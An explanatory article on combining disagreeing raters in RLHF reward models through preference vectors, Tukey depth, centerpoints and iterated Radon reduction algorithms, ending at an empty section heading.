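# Combining raters' preference vectors with approximate centerpoints: iterated Radon reduction in reward modelling

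## How do reward models combine raters who disagree?

A reward model is a program that scores an AI system's responses so that developers can train the system to produce responses with higher scores. The scores are based on the choices of raters (also called annotators, labelers or voters), who read two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. Raters often disagree, but the model gives each response a single score, so the training process has to settle the disagreement somehow.

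Iterated Radon reduction, a randomized algorithm from computational geometry, is one candidate for combining raters who disagree. It takes a list of numbers for each rater, treats each list as a point in a high-dimensional space, and looks for a point that lies deep among them. Such a point is called an approximate centerpoint and is a high-dimensional relative of the median. Nobody appears to have published an experiment that combines raters this way, so the case for it rests on theorems, worked examples and results from related methods.

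### From comparisons to scores

Reward models are part of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard method for fitting language models to what people want. Developers first fit the reward model to raters' choices, then adjust the language model so that its responses score higher, with a penalty for drifting far from the original model. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, warn that the second stage can magnify faults in the first, because under strong optimization even a small gap between two scores can shift a lot of probability from one response to the other.

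The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model. If r(a) and r(b) are the scores of two responses, the probability that a rater picks a is

P(a over b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(a) − r(b)))).

The model gives a response a 50% chance of being preferred if the two scores are equal, about 73% if it leads by one point, and about 88% if it leads by two. Developers fit r by minimizing a loss, the sum of log(1 + e^(−(r(chosen) − r(rejected)))) over all comparisons. A comparison adds 0.69 to the loss if the two scores are equal, 0.13 if the chosen response leads by two points, and 2.13 if it trails by two.

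This formula uses a single r for all raters. As Halpern and colleagues put it, the method treats raters as interchangeable and their conflicting answers as noisy observations of a common truth. That is reasonable when raters are checking arithmetic, but much less so when they are judging whether a joke about religion is acceptable.

The way r is built helps show how raters can have separate places in the model. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) describes a popular design with two parts. A pretrained language model turns a prompt and response x into a feature vector φ(x), which is a list of d numbers, and a small "head" turns that vector into a score. If the developers freeze the features and use a linear head, the reward is the inner product r(x) = ⟨θ, φ(x)⟩, which multiplies each feature by a weight in θ and adds up the results.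 Halpern and colleagues treat this as a convenient special case, since developers often train the features along with the head. The geometry below depends on the features staying fixed.

Raters can still disagree after a reward model is given more features. Dong and colleagues proved that a richer feature map loses less information about preferences but can also reveal more majority cycles. In such a cycle, most raters prefer a to b, most prefer b to c, and most prefer c to a, so a model that gives each response a single score cannot match all three preferences.

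### A comparison cuts the space in two

Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, give each rater i a preference vector θ_i, a personal set of weights on the d features. Rater i's reward for x is then ⟨θ_i, φ(x)⟩, and the rater prefers a to b exactly when

⟨θ_i, φ(a) − φ(b)⟩ > 0.

Take an invented case with two features, detail and warmth. Response a has features (3, 1) and response b has (1, 2).

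| Rater | Preference vector | Reward for a | Reward for b | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1) | 7 | 4 | a |
| 2 | (1, 3) | 6 | 7 | b |
| 3 | (−1, 2) | −1 | 3 | b |

The difference φ(a) − φ(b) is (2, −1), so a rater prefers a whenever twice the weight on detail exceeds the weight on warmth. The preference vectors that meet this condition are all those on one side of a straight line through the origin. Rater 1's vector is on one side of the line, and those of raters 2 and 3 are on the other. With d features, the line becomes a hyperplane, a flat surface of d − 1 dimensions, and each side of it is a halfspace. The number of raters who prefer a is therefore the number of their vectors in one halfspace.

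Every further pair of responses adds another cut through the origin, and together the cuts divide the space into cones, one for each ranking that some vector can produce. Many rankings have no cone. Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026) give an example in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* with three responses and a single feature, which takes the values 0, 1 and 2. A positive weight ranks the responses in one order and a negative weight in the reverse order, so no weight can produce the other four of the six possible rankings. Voters in an ordinary election, by contrast, can rank the candidates in any order. The list of candidates is also short and fixed, whereas a reward model, as Dai and Fleisig point out, must score responses that no rater has seen.

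### Three routes from many raters to one reward

Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *The End Justifies the Mean*, sort the existing approaches by the stage at which the combining happens.

The standard RLHF pipeline pools all raters' comparisons and fits one model to them, which implicitly applies a voting rule. With unlimited data and a score that can be set independently for each response, Bradley–Terry training ranks responses by their Borda score, the chance that a random rater prefers the response to a random alternative. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) illustrates the effect with five people and three colours. Two people rank red, green, blue; three rank blue, red, green. Red gets 7 pairwise wins, blue 6 and green 2, so the trained model scores red highest even though three of the five people like blue best. That result can be defended, since red is nobody's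 last choice, but pooling the comparisons builds in a choice about how to treat disagreement without making it explicit.

A second approach, virtual democracy, fits a separate model to each person and has the models vote. This keeps the raters' preferences separate but requires a vote on every new case.

The third approach also fits a vector to each rater, but then combines the vectors into one, which serves as an ordinary reward model. A rule for combining them is called an aggregator, and the centerpoint is one example. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) learns the rater vectors on top of features that all raters share, and *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) likewise gives each rater personal weights over common features. Baharav and colleagues study this approach as a best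 case, because if good aggregation is impossible even when every rater's vector is known, methods that start with less information are unlikely to achieve it.

### How pooled training can overrule everyone

These approaches can be judged by two minimal standards that *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) adapts from voting theory.

*Pareto optimality*: if every rater prefers a to b, the combined reward must score a above b.

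Under *pairwise majority consistency*, if a ranking agrees with the majority on every pair of responses and some vector can produce it, the combined reward must produce it too. The standard doesn't apply when the majority preferences form a cycle.

Ge and colleagues coined the name "linear social choice" for the problem of meeting such standards with a linear reward, and in 2024 they proved that pooled training can fail both. The theorem covers Bradley–Terry training and almost any other convex loss, and it holds even if every rater supplies a complete ranking. Their counterexample has two camps and six responses: three whose order the camps dispute, plus a near-copy of each. Both camps agree about one response and its near-copy, and the fitted reward gets that pair backwards. (Nasipuri and colleagues found a wrong parameter value in the proof, which is correctable and leaves the theorem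 standing.)

A fitting procedure can get a unanimous comparison wrong. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) shows this with a single rater. To illustrate the example with numbers, suppose the rater's vector is (0.1, 1) and the three responses sit at (1, 0), (0, 0) and (−0.01, 0.01). The rater slightly prefers the third response to the second. If the fitted vector must have length one and points in the rater's own direction, the total loss is about 1.98. If it points along (1, 0), the loss drops to about 1.32, because that direction widens the score gap in both comparisons that involve the distant first response. But it also scores the third response at −0.01, below the second at 0. The best unit vector lies very close to (1, 0), so it also reverses the rater's preference between these two responses.

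With several raters, disagreement limits the vector's length, so the limit doesn't have to be imposed separately. When two raters dispute a pair, the loss contains one term that penalizes a large gap in one direction and another that penalizes a large gap in the other. Together, these terms keep the vector short, so widening the gap on one unanimous pair can narrow it on another.

Hollender and Kraiczy then showed that Pareto optimality and majority consistency can still fail with more flexible rewards. Both can fail for polynomial rewards of any fixed degree, even with only two features and three raters, and Pareto optimality can also fail for small neural networks with one hidden layer of fixed width. Ideal data, in which comparisons point equally in all directions and have the same length, restores Pareto optimality for linear rewards. Developers can easily rescale the lengths, but covering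 all directions may require reweighting the comparisons or collecting more. Majority consistency can fail even with ideal data, though Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that it is always desirable. With two opposed groups, it makes the combined vector jump from one group's direction to the other's as the split passes 50%, where many people would prefer something in between.

Some repairs leave the data alone. Ge and colleagues built a voting rule that meets both standards by filling the ranking one place at a time, checking at each step that some vector can still produce the result and that no unanimous preference is broken. The rule assumes that each rater's ranking comes from some vector. Nasipuri and colleagues drop that assumption and allow each response a small correction, which they call slack, to its linear score. They compute the least total slack that satisfies the standards. This minimum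 also measures how far the raters' judgments are from anything a linear reward can express.

Corrections for known responses can't be applied to new ones, so Nasipuri and colleagues also designed a version that relies on the linear part as much as possible. They tested it on data from the Habermas Machine, a project in which groups of five people ranked four AI-written statements on a question for deliberation. On 500 questions, linear Bradley–Terry training reversed 17.51% of the unanimous and majority preferences, while the new method's linear part reversed 1.39%. Among unanimous preferences alone, the share reversed fell from 2.24% to 0.44%. These figures cover the same preferences that the method was fitting, with 768 features to fit them, so they don't show how well it carries over to unseen responses.

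### The mean, and what one rater can do to it

Combining the raters' vectors directly avoids the unanimity failure, even with a simple arithmetic mean. Suppose every rater prefers a to b, so that ⟨θ_i, φ(a) − φ(b)⟩ is positive for all i. The average of these inner products is also positive, so the mean vector scores a above b. This holds for every pair of responses, seen or unseen, as long as the fitted vectors accurately represent the raters' preferences.

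The mean is also the default in the few papers Baharav and colleagues found that combine individual models directly. It is the point with the smallest sum of squared distances to the raters' vectors. Because rewards are linear, it also gives each response the average of the raters' rewards, as Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) explain in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*. In the example above, the mean is (2/3, 2), which scores a at 4 and b at about 4.67, the averages of the two reward columns. Wojtowicz and colleagues further justify the mean with a 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. He showed that if a group's preferences obey the standard axioms for choice under risk, and the group is indifferent whenever all its members are, then the group's utility must be a weighted sum of the members' utilities.

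A weighted sum only makes sense if the raters' utilities share a scale. Rater 1's vector (2, 1) and the doubled vector (4, 2) rank all responses identically, but under Bradley–Terry the longer vector describes someone who picks their preferred response more reliably. So a steady rater gets a longer vector than a hesitant one with the same tastes, whether or not the steady rater cares more. If some vector matches every answer a rater gave, there is no best fit unless the developers cap or penalize the vector's length, because stretching it always lowers the loss.

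The mean depends on these lengths. Doubling rater 1's vector changes none of the raters' choices, but it moves the mean to (4/3, 7/3), which scores a at about 6.33 and b at 6. As a result, a now ranks above b for the group, although two of the three raters prefer b.

A rater who is willing to misreport can shift the mean far more. Suppose rater 1 wants the group to ignore warmth and use the vector (1, 0). The other two vectors add up to (0, 5), so reporting (3, −5) moves the mean to (1, 0). In general, one of n raters can put the mean at any point z by reporting n·z minus the sum of the others' vectors. In a bigger group, the rater only has to exaggerate more. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) proves a related result for a published training method that maximizes raters' average welfare. A single strategic rater can make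 the trained system almost arbitrarily bad for the group by overstating a preference about a feature that nobody really cares about.

Developers can limit each rater's influence on the mean by capping the length of the vectors. If no vector is longer than B, one rater can shift the mean of n vectors by at most 2B/n. Baharav and colleagues give every vector length one, which discards how strongly each rater feels. With unit vectors, one rater's report can still greatly change the mean's direction if the others nearly cancel out. The mean can also leave a minority almost entirely overruled, even when every rater reports honestly.

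Kleine Buening and colleagues replace the mean with a median. In one dimension, this prevents a rater who is already above the median from raising it by reporting a higher number. Preference vectors with many features have no single order from low to high, so a median for them has to be defined separately.

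## What is a centerpoint, and what does it promise raters?

If a reward model has a single feature, each rater's preference vector is one number, and these numbers have an ordinary median. At least half of the numbers are at or below the median, and at least half are at or above it.

With several features, taking the median of each weight separately can reverse a preference that every rater shares, which the mean never does. Suppose three raters have the vectors (3, −1, −1), (−1, 3, −1) and (−1, −1, 3), and response a has one more unit of every feature than response b. Each rater scores a one point above b, since 3 − 1 − 1 = 1. But the median of each weight is −1, and the vector (−1, −1, −1) scores a three points below b.

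### Depth instead of order

A better extension uses another property of the median, which is that any ray on a line that includes the median also includes at least half of the raters. With more features, a closed halfspace takes the place of the ray. The Tukey depth of a point is the smallest share of the raters' vectors in any closed halfspace that contains the point. One can find it by rotating a hyperplane about the point through every possible angle and taking the smallest share of raters on either side, counting those on the hyperplane itself.

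The statistician John Tukey proposed depth in 1975 as a way to visualize two-dimensional data. But Nagy, Schütt and Werner (2018), in *Data depth and floating body*, trace closely related shapes in geometry back to 1822. They illustrate depth with 47 stars in the constellation Cygnus, plotted by temperature and light intensity. Four giant stars pull the mean away from the rest, but the deepest point stays inside the main cluster.

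*Centerpoints with Few Radon Points* (da Fonseca and Dutta, 2026) defines a β-centerpoint as a point for which every closed halfspace containing it also contains at least a share β of the vectors. In other words, its Tukey depth is at least β. An exact centerpoint has depth at least 1/(d+1), where d is the number of features. A Tukey median is a point of greatest depth. *Optimal Algorithms for Geometric Centers and Depth* (Chan, Har-Peled and Jones, 2021) puts that depth between 1/(d+1) and about one half, provided no two raters have the same vector.

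None of these points has to be unique. The three raters in the earlier example have vectors (2, 1), (1, 3) and (−1, 2). Every point in the triangle they form has depth one third, so every point is both an exact centerpoint and a Tukey median. A developer who wants a single centerpoint for these raters therefore has to specify which one.

### Why an exact centerpoint always exists

The proof uses Helly's theorem, which is about convex sets. A set is convex if it contains the whole segment between any two of its points. Under Helly's theorem, if every d+1 sets in a finite collection of at least d+1 convex sets in d dimensions share a point, then all of them share a point. On a line, intervals that overlap in pairs must therefore all overlap somewhere. In the plane, overlapping in pairs isn't enough, since any two sides of a triangle meet but no point lies on all three.

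*Caratheodory's Theorem in Depth* (2015) recounts that in 1947, nearly thirty years before Tukey's work, Rado used Helly's theorem to show that deep points exist in any dimension d. For n raters, the argument begins by defining a group as large if it contains more than a fraction d/(d+1) of them.

1. For each large group, take the convex hull of its vectors, meaning the smallest convex set that contains them. There are only finitely many groups, so there are finitely many hulls.
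2. Pick any d+1 large groups. Each leaves out fewer than n/(d+1) raters, so together they leave out fewer than n. At least one rater therefore belongs to all the groups, and that rater's vector lies in all their hulls.
3. By Helly's theorem, some point z lies in the hull of every large group.
4. Suppose a closed halfspace contained z but fewer than n/(d+1) raters. The remaining raters would form a large group entirely on the other side. Their hull would be on the other side too, so it couldn't contain z, which contradicts step 3.

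So z has depth at least 1/(d+1). With d+1 raters or fewer, the only large group is everyone, so any point in the hull can serve as z. With two features and six raters, for example, a large group has five or six members. Any three such groups leave out at most three raters in total, so at least three raters belong to all three groups.

No higher bound holds for every set of raters. *No-Dimensional Tverberg Partitions Revisited* (Har-Peled and Robson, 2024) gives the standard example, which places d+1 equal clusters at the corners of a simplex (a triangle in the plane, a tetrahedron in three dimensions). For any point in the simplex, there is a corner whose opposite face (in a triangle, the opposite side) doesn't contain the point, because no point lies on every face. The hyperplane through the point parallel to that face has the chosen corner on one side and all the others strictly on the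 other, so the point has depth at most 1/(d+1). Points outside the simplex have depth zero.

### From depth to rankings

For two responses a and b, let v = φ(a) − φ(b), and call ⟨θ_i, v⟩ rater i's lead for a. A lead of zero means the rater is indifferent.

Let z be a β-centerpoint, and draw the hyperplane through z perpendicular to v. Both closed halfspaces bounded by this hyperplane contain z, so each contains at least a share β of the raters. It follows that

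- at least a share β of raters have a lead no greater than z's, and
- at least a share β have a lead no smaller than z's.

Suppose more than a share 1 − β of raters strictly prefer a. Then fewer than a share β have a lead of zero or below. If z's lead were zero or below, at least a share β of raters would also have leads of zero or below, which is a contradiction. So z must rank a strictly above b. The same argument with the other halfspace shows that z must rank b strictly above a if more than a share 1 − β of raters strictly prefer b. Indifferent raters don't count towards either supermajority, and z can score the responses equally only if neither side has more than a share 1 − β of the raters.

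For an exact centerpoint, the threshold is d/(d+1).

| Features | Minimum depth | Preferences it must respect | Out of 90 raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | more than one half | 46 or more |
| 2 | 1/3 | more than two thirds | 61 or more |
| 8 | 1/9 | more than eight ninths | 81 or more |

These thresholds are for the worst case, and a deeper point respects smaller majorities. If the raters' vectors are arranged symmetrically around some point, that point has depth at least one half and respects every strict majority. But fast algorithms guarantee a depth of only about 1/d², which raises the threshold.

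The argument also applies to the features of a single response, not just to a difference between two, because the hyperplane through z doesn't have to pass through the origin. At least a share β of raters must therefore score any response as high as z does or higher, and at least β must score it as low or lower. With eight features and an exact centerpoint, each of these shares is more than a tenth.

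### What about unanimity and simple majorities?

A centerpoint needs only positive depth to satisfy unanimity. Every such centerpoint lies in the convex hull of the raters' vectors, and any point there is a weighted average of those vectors with no negative weights, so it satisfies Pareto optimality for the same reason as the mean. It also meets the broader form of the standard that Hollender and Kraiczy define over all directions in feature space. As with the mean, this depends on the fitted vectors being accurate.

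Pareto optimality is a weak requirement, though, since a rule that always copies rater 1's vector satisfies it. Hollender and Kraiczy also point out that unanimous agreement on a comparison becomes less likely as the number of raters grows. With hundreds of raters, the supermajority guarantee is more useful, at least if there are few features. With 768 features, the threshold is 768/769, so for a group of 769 raters or fewer, the guarantee applies only when they all agree.

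An exact centerpoint can rank two options differently from a simple majority of raters. In the triangle of raters above, rater 1's vector (2, 1) is an exact centerpoint, and it ranks a above b although two of the three raters prefer b. This doesn't violate the guarantee, which applies only when more than two thirds of raters agree.

We can use a voting cycle to settle whether some other linear reward could do better. The simplex example isn't enough, because comparisons of responses only use hyperplanes through the origin. Suppose three equal camps have the vectors below, and the responses a, b and c have features (2, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 2).

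| Camp | Vector | Score for a | Score for b | Score for c | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 0 | a, b, c |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 2 | c, a, b |
| 3 | (−1, −1) | −3 | −1 | −2 | b, c, a |

With two features, three equal camps of raters can form a cycle in which exactly two thirds of raters prefer response a to b, two thirds prefer b to c, and two thirds prefer c to a. No set of scores can match all three preferences. With d features, d+1 equal camps can form a cycle of d+1 responses in which d camps prefer each response to the next. No rule can therefore guarantee that it will respect every preference held by a share d/(d+1) of raters. Preferences held by more than that share cannot form a cycle, because an exact centerpoint respects all of them at once.

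Simple majorities offer no such guarantee. Majority preferences can form cycles, which Nasipuri and colleagues break by dropping some of those preferences while keeping every unanimous one. Even without a cycle, there may be no solution. Ge and colleagues give an example in which the majority preferences form a proper ranking that no preference vector can produce.

### Agreement on more than one comparison

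Equivalently, a β-centerpoint is a point that lies in every convex set holding more than a share 1 − β of the raters. If such a set missed the point, a hyperplane would separate the point from the hull of the raters in the set, leaving fewer than β of the raters on the point's side. *Depth based on translates of a convex body* (2026) uses the same kind of separation to compare Tukey depth with a depth based on shifted copies of one shape. Conversely, a point in every such set is a β-centerpoint, because if a closed halfspace contained the point and fewer than β of the raters, the other side would be a convex set with more than 1 − β of them that missed the point.

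This form is useful for agreement about the weights themselves. If a reward model has eight features and more than eight ninths of the raters give warmth a weight between 1 and 2, an exact centerpoint does too. But the set of vectors the raters agree on must be convex. If every rater gives warmth a weight of either 1 or 5, the centerpoint can give it 3, which no rater chose.

### Feature units don't matter, but vector lengths do

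Suppose developers measure detail in hundreds of words and then switch to counting single words. The feature's values grow by a factor of 100, and the weights that express the same preferences shrink by a factor of 100. The centerpoint's weight on detail shrinks by the same factor, so every response keeps its score.

This is an instance of affine equivariance. An affine map multiplies every vector by an invertible matrix and adds a fixed vector. It turns halfspaces into halfspaces containing the same raters, so depths don't change, and a centerpoint of the old vectors becomes a centerpoint of the new ones. This property suits reward models because the coordinates of a neural network's feature vector usually have no natural units, and developers could mix them into new coordinates without losing information. The mean is also affine equivariant, but the geometric median, the point with the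 smallest total distance to the raters' vectors, is not, because changing one feature's units changes the distances unevenly.

Equivariance applies only to the combining step. If developers penalize long vectors when they fit each rater's preferences, a change of units can still alter the fitted preferences.

It also requires the same map for every rater. Multiplying one rater's vector by ten doesn't change how that rater ranks responses, but it can move the centerpoint. Suppose response a has one more unit of detail than response b and one less unit of warmth.

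| Rater | Preference vector | Choice | With rater 1's vector multiplied by ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 12) | b | (30, 120) |
| 2 | (0, 12) | b | (0, 12) |
| 3 | (6, 0) | a | (6, 0) |
| 4 | (12, 0) | a | (12, 0) |
| Centerpoint | (4, 8) | b | (7, 5), which chooses a |

The four vectors are the corners of a four-sided figure, and the only exact centerpoint is where its diagonals cross. Any closed halfspace containing the crossing includes an end of each diagonal, so it contains at least two raters' vectors. Every other point lies in some closed halfspace that contains at most one rater's vector. Stretching rater 1's vector tilts one diagonal and moves the crossing from (4, 8) to (7, 5). The group now prefers a, the opposite of what rater 1 wants.

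However long rater 1's vector becomes, the centerpoint never gets past (7.2, 4.8), whereas the mean moves from (5.25, 6) to (12, 33) and would continue as the vector grew. Even the limited effect on the centerpoint is hard to justify if the vector's length reflects only how consistently a rater answers or how heavily the fitting procedure penalized long vectors.

Scaling every vector to length one, as with the mean, removes the effect of rater scale but makes the centerpoint depend on feature units. For example, the vectors (3, 4) and (5, 0) both have length 5. If the first feature's values double, the same preferences become (1.5, 4) and (2.5, 0), with lengths of about 4.3 and 2.5, so normalizing shrinks the first vector more than the second. Developers could instead scale each vector so that the rater's scores have a standard deviation of one over a fixed set of responses. The centerpoint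 would then depend on the choice of responses rather than on feature units.

### Depth for directions

Rankings depend only on a vector's direction, so another option is to define depth for directions. Angular halfspace depth, which dates from 1987, uses only halfspaces whose boundary passes through the origin. These are exactly the halfspaces that comparisons of responses produce. A direction's depth is the smallest share of raters who agree with it on any comparison the features could express, counting indifference as agreement.

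This removes both scale problems. Stretching a rater's vector doesn't change its direction, and *Theoretical properties of angular halfspace depth* (Nagy and Laketa, 2024) notes that the depth also stays the same under any invertible linear map of all the vectors. The paper shows that some direction always has depth at least 1/(d+1), so the supermajority guarantee carries over unchanged.

The guarantee improves if all the raters agree on even one comparison, say between a fluent answer and a string of random characters. Rescaling each rater's vector so that the preferred answer leads by exactly one puts all the vectors on a flat surface with d − 1 dimensions, where an ordinary centerpoint has depth at least 1/d. The threshold falls from two thirds to one half with two features, and from eight ninths to seven eighths with eight.

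The three raters with vectors (2, 1), (1, 3) and (−1, 2) show the difference. All of them give warmth a positive weight, so they agree that more warmth is better when detail is equal. Dividing each vector by its weight on warmth gives (2, 1), (1/3, 1) and (−1/2, 1). The median of the first coordinates is 1/3, which corresponds to rater 2's direction. Response b scores higher in that direction, and two of the three raters also prefer it. Ordinary Tukey depth couldn't choose among the points in the triangle because it gives them all the same depth.

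Directional depth has drawbacks. It doesn't determine the length of the combined vector, so developers have to decide separately how large the gaps between scores should be, and the limits on individual scores no longer apply. One careless rater can also spoil the unanimous comparison. *Polar Depth for Potentially Heavy-Tailed Data* (2026) notes that angular depth always takes its lowest value throughout some open half of the sphere of directions, and works best when the data are concentrated in the other half. If the raters' directions surround the origin, depth may not distinguish between directions at all. In the three-camp cycle above, every direction has depth exactly one third.

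## How does iterated Radon reduction find one?

Helly's theorem proves that an exact centerpoint exists but doesn't give a quick way to find it. The exact centerpoints form a convex region, and each of its flat sides lies on a hyperplane through d of the raters' vectors. Linear programming, which solves systems of linear inequalities, can find a point in this region, but the number of inequalities grows very quickly. With eight features and 1,000 raters, there are about 2.4 × 10^19 groups of eight raters, and any of them may supply a side. Har-Peled and Robson report that the method of Chan and colleagues finds a Tukey median of n vectors in about n^(d−1) steps, or 10^21 here. They think a much faster exact method is unlikely.

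*Approximating Center Points with Iterated Radon Points* (Clarkson, Eppstein and colleagues, 1996) describes a method that trades depth for speed. It takes a few vectors at random, replaces them with a point that lies between them, and repeats, without examining any hyperplanes.

### Radon points

In 1921 Johann Radon proved that any d+2 points in d dimensions can be split into two groups whose convex hulls meet. A point where the hulls meet is called a Radon point, and the proof gives a way to compute one.

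1. Give each vector x_i an unknown multiplier λ_i. Require the multipliers to add up to zero, and require the sum of the products λ_i x_i to be the zero vector. This makes d+1 equations, one for the total and one for each feature. There are d+2 unknowns, so some solution has multipliers that aren't all zero.
2. Put the vectors with positive multipliers in one group and the rest in the other. Because the multipliers add up to zero, some are positive and some are negative. If the positive ones add up to σ, the negative ones add up to −σ.
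3. Divide every multiplier by σ. The positive group's multipliers are now the weights of a weighted average. Moving the negative terms to the other side of the equation turns them into weights too, and the two weighted averages are equal. This shared point lies in both hulls.

Suppose four raters have the vectors (0, 0), (4, 4), (0, 2) and (2, 0). The equations are

λ₁ + λ₂ + λ₃ + λ₄ = 0
4λ₂ + 2λ₄ = 0
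4λ₂ + 2λ₃ = 0

Setting λ₂ = 1 gives the multipliers 3, 1, −2 and −2. The positive ones add up to 4, so the Radon point is three quarters of (0, 0) plus one quarter of (4, 4), which is (1, 1). The midpoint of (0, 2) and (2, 0) is also (1, 1).

On a graph, the Radon point is where the segment between the first two vectors crosses the segment between the other two. If one of the four vectors lies inside the triangle formed by the other three, that vector is the Radon point. With a single feature, the Radon point of three numbers is their median.

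Any halfspace that contains a Radon point also contains at least one vector from each group. Otherwise, one group's hull would lie entirely outside the halfspace, and so would the Radon point. The halfspace therefore contains at least two of the d+2 inputs. So whenever the Radon point scores a above b, at least one rater in each group prefers a.

### Why repetition moves points inwards

A Radon point can be shallow in the whole pool, because the d+2 raters used to compute it may be unusual. Repeating the step makes a shallow result unlikely.

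Take a halfspace that contains a share p of the points, and draw d+2 points at random. Their Radon point can only land in the halfspace if at least two of the draws did. There are (d+2 choose 2) = (d+1)(d+2)/2 pairs of draws, and both members of a given pair land there with probability p². The probability that the new point lands there is therefore at most

(d+1)(d+2)/2 × p².

This bound is smaller than p exactly when p is below 2/((d+1)(d+2)). With two features, the threshold is 1/6. If a halfspace starts with 10% of the points, a first-round Radon point has at most a 6% chance of falling in it. Over the next four rounds, the bound drops to 2.2%, 0.28%, 0.005% and about one in 75 million. If the halfspace starts with 20%, the first bound is 24%, so the argument fails.

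After enough rounds, the result is very unlikely to lie in any halfspace whose initial share of the points was well below the threshold. The guaranteed depth falls from about 1/d for an exact centerpoint to about 1/d². With eight features, for example, the threshold is 1/45, whereas an exact centerpoint has depth 1/9. If a halfspace holds a share 1/(d+1) of the points, a group of d+2 draws includes about one of them on average, but with many features it includes two or more about a quarter of the time, which is too often for the share to shrink. Groups with two or more become rare enough only when the share is around 2/d².

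Part of the loss comes from counting pairs, which counts a group with three draws in the halfspace three times. With one feature, the exact probability is 3p² − 2p³, which is below p whenever p is below one half. The rounds therefore approach the true median (or the larger camp's position if there are only two camps), although counting pairs only guarantees a depth of up to 1/3. The exact calculation helps less as the number of features grows. It raises the threshold from 0.167 to 0.232 with two features, but only from 1/45 to about 1/39 with eight.

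Clarkson and colleagues also assume that every Radon point falls as close to the edge as the two-input rule allows. Actual Radon points can be closer to the centre, so the result may be deeper than guaranteed.

### From a tree to a population

The simplest version of the algorithm is a tree. Each leaf is the vector of a randomly chosen rater, and each point above the leaves is the Radon point of the d+2 points below it. The point at the top is the output. If T is the threshold 2/((d+1)(d+2)), a tree with h levels of Radon points puts its output in a given halfspace with probability at most

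T × (p/T)^(2^h).

The output has to avoid every shallow halfspace, so the failure probabilities add up over all of them. Even so, with eight features and 1,000 raters, six levels guarantee a quality of 1/100 with a failure probability below 0.01%. The tree has a million leaves and 111,111 Radon points, which a computer can calculate quickly.

The number of levels grows slowly, but each extra level multiplies the number of leaves by d+2. With 768 features and a million raters, aiming for half the threshold takes 14 levels and more than 10^40 leaves. The proof requires this many, but experiments have needed far fewer. Clarkson and colleagues found that about 800 leaves were enough in three dimensions and 1,000 in four, however many points they started with.

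For higher dimensions, they keep a population of points and reuse them:

1. Start with the n raters' vectors.
2. Draw n random groups of d+2 points and compute the Radon point of each group.
3. Replace the whole population with these n Radon points.
4. Repeat for about d + log log n rounds, then output any point.

While a shallow halfspace still contains many points, squaring quickly reduces their number. The last few take longer to remove. Each round probably removes them, but the proof has to cover an enormous number of halfspaces at once, so the chance of any points remaining in a given halfspace must be very small. The extra rounds needed to achieve this account for the d in the number of rounds. If the population is somewhat larger than d⁴, every final point is very likely to have depth at least 2/(3e(d+1)(d+2)), or roughly 1/(4d²).

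Har-Peled and Jones (2019), in *Journey to the Center of the Point Set*, replace the rounds with single steps:

1. Mark a random point for deletion.
2. Draw d+2 points at random, allowing repeats, and add their Radon point to the population.
3. Delete the marked point.
4. Repeat until the shallow halfspaces are very likely to be empty, then output any point.

They analyze this as an urn game in which the red balls are the points in one shallow halfspace. The number of red balls can rise only if at least two of the draws are red, which has probability at most (d+2)²p²/2. The number falls if the marked ball is red and the new one isn't, which has probability close to p. If p is at most 2/(3(d+2)²), a rise is at most half as likely as a fall.

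The number of red balls therefore follows a random walk. Each step that changes the number lowers it with probability at least 2/3. If the number starts far enough below the limit, it almost certainly reaches zero before it reaches the limit. It then stays at zero, because a new red ball requires two old ones. Removing the last red balls takes most of the running time, because when only one of N balls is red, it takes about N steps on average to mark it.

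Later papers quote two different qualities for this algorithm because the original paper has two theorems. The simpler analysis gives (1−ϑ)/(2(d+2)²). The refined analysis gives (1−γ)/(d+2)² for any fixed γ between 0 and 1, but the running time grows as γ shrinks. With eight features and a small γ, the better guarantee is just under 1/100.

### Guaranteeing one point instead of all of them

Both population methods guarantee that every final point is deep, but a reward model needs only one vector. da Fonseca and Dutta use this to reduce the number of rounds. Their algorithm, from November 2026, works as follows:

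1. If there are at most 4(d+1)(d+2) raters, return any rater's vector.
2. Otherwise, make the raters' vectors the first layer, or a random sample of them if the pool is very large.
3. Build the next layer from the Radon points of random groups of d+2 points in the layer below. Each new layer has about d³ log d points.
4. After about log² d layers, draw a final group of d+2 points and output its Radon point.

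The first step is valid because any closed halfspace containing a rater's vector contains at least that rater. With eight features, this step applies to pools of up to 360 raters, so a quality of 1/360 is a weak requirement in a small pool.

The proof tracks the probability that k random points in a layer all lie in the same shallow halfspace. A point can lie in that halfspace only if two of its parents do, so the k points need up to 2k parents there, or fewer if they share any. Most of the technical work goes into showing that sharing doesn't happen too often. Tracing this requirement back through the layers shows that the k points are extremely unlikely to lie in the same shallow halfspace. The output can be shallow only if the final group includes two points from the same shallow halfspace, so a few shallow points in the last layer do little harm.

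The guaranteed quality is (1−ε)/(4(d+1)(d+2)), where ε is any number between 0 and 1. This is slightly better than the guarantee of the 1996 rounds and about four times worse than the best guarantee from Har-Peled and Jones. The proof also requires that no d+1 of the raters' vectors lie on the same hyperplane. Developers would first have to deal with identical vectors, perhaps by adding tiny random changes.

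The newest method doesn't always take the least computation. With eight features, 1,000 raters and a 1% failure probability, the paper's formulas give 17 layers of 82,201 points, or about 1.4 million Radon points. The tree above needed only 111,111 and guaranteed a better quality. Layers take much less computation when there are many features. With 768 features and a million raters, they require about six trillion Radon points, far fewer than a tree with 10^40 leaves would.

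### Splitting into more than two groups

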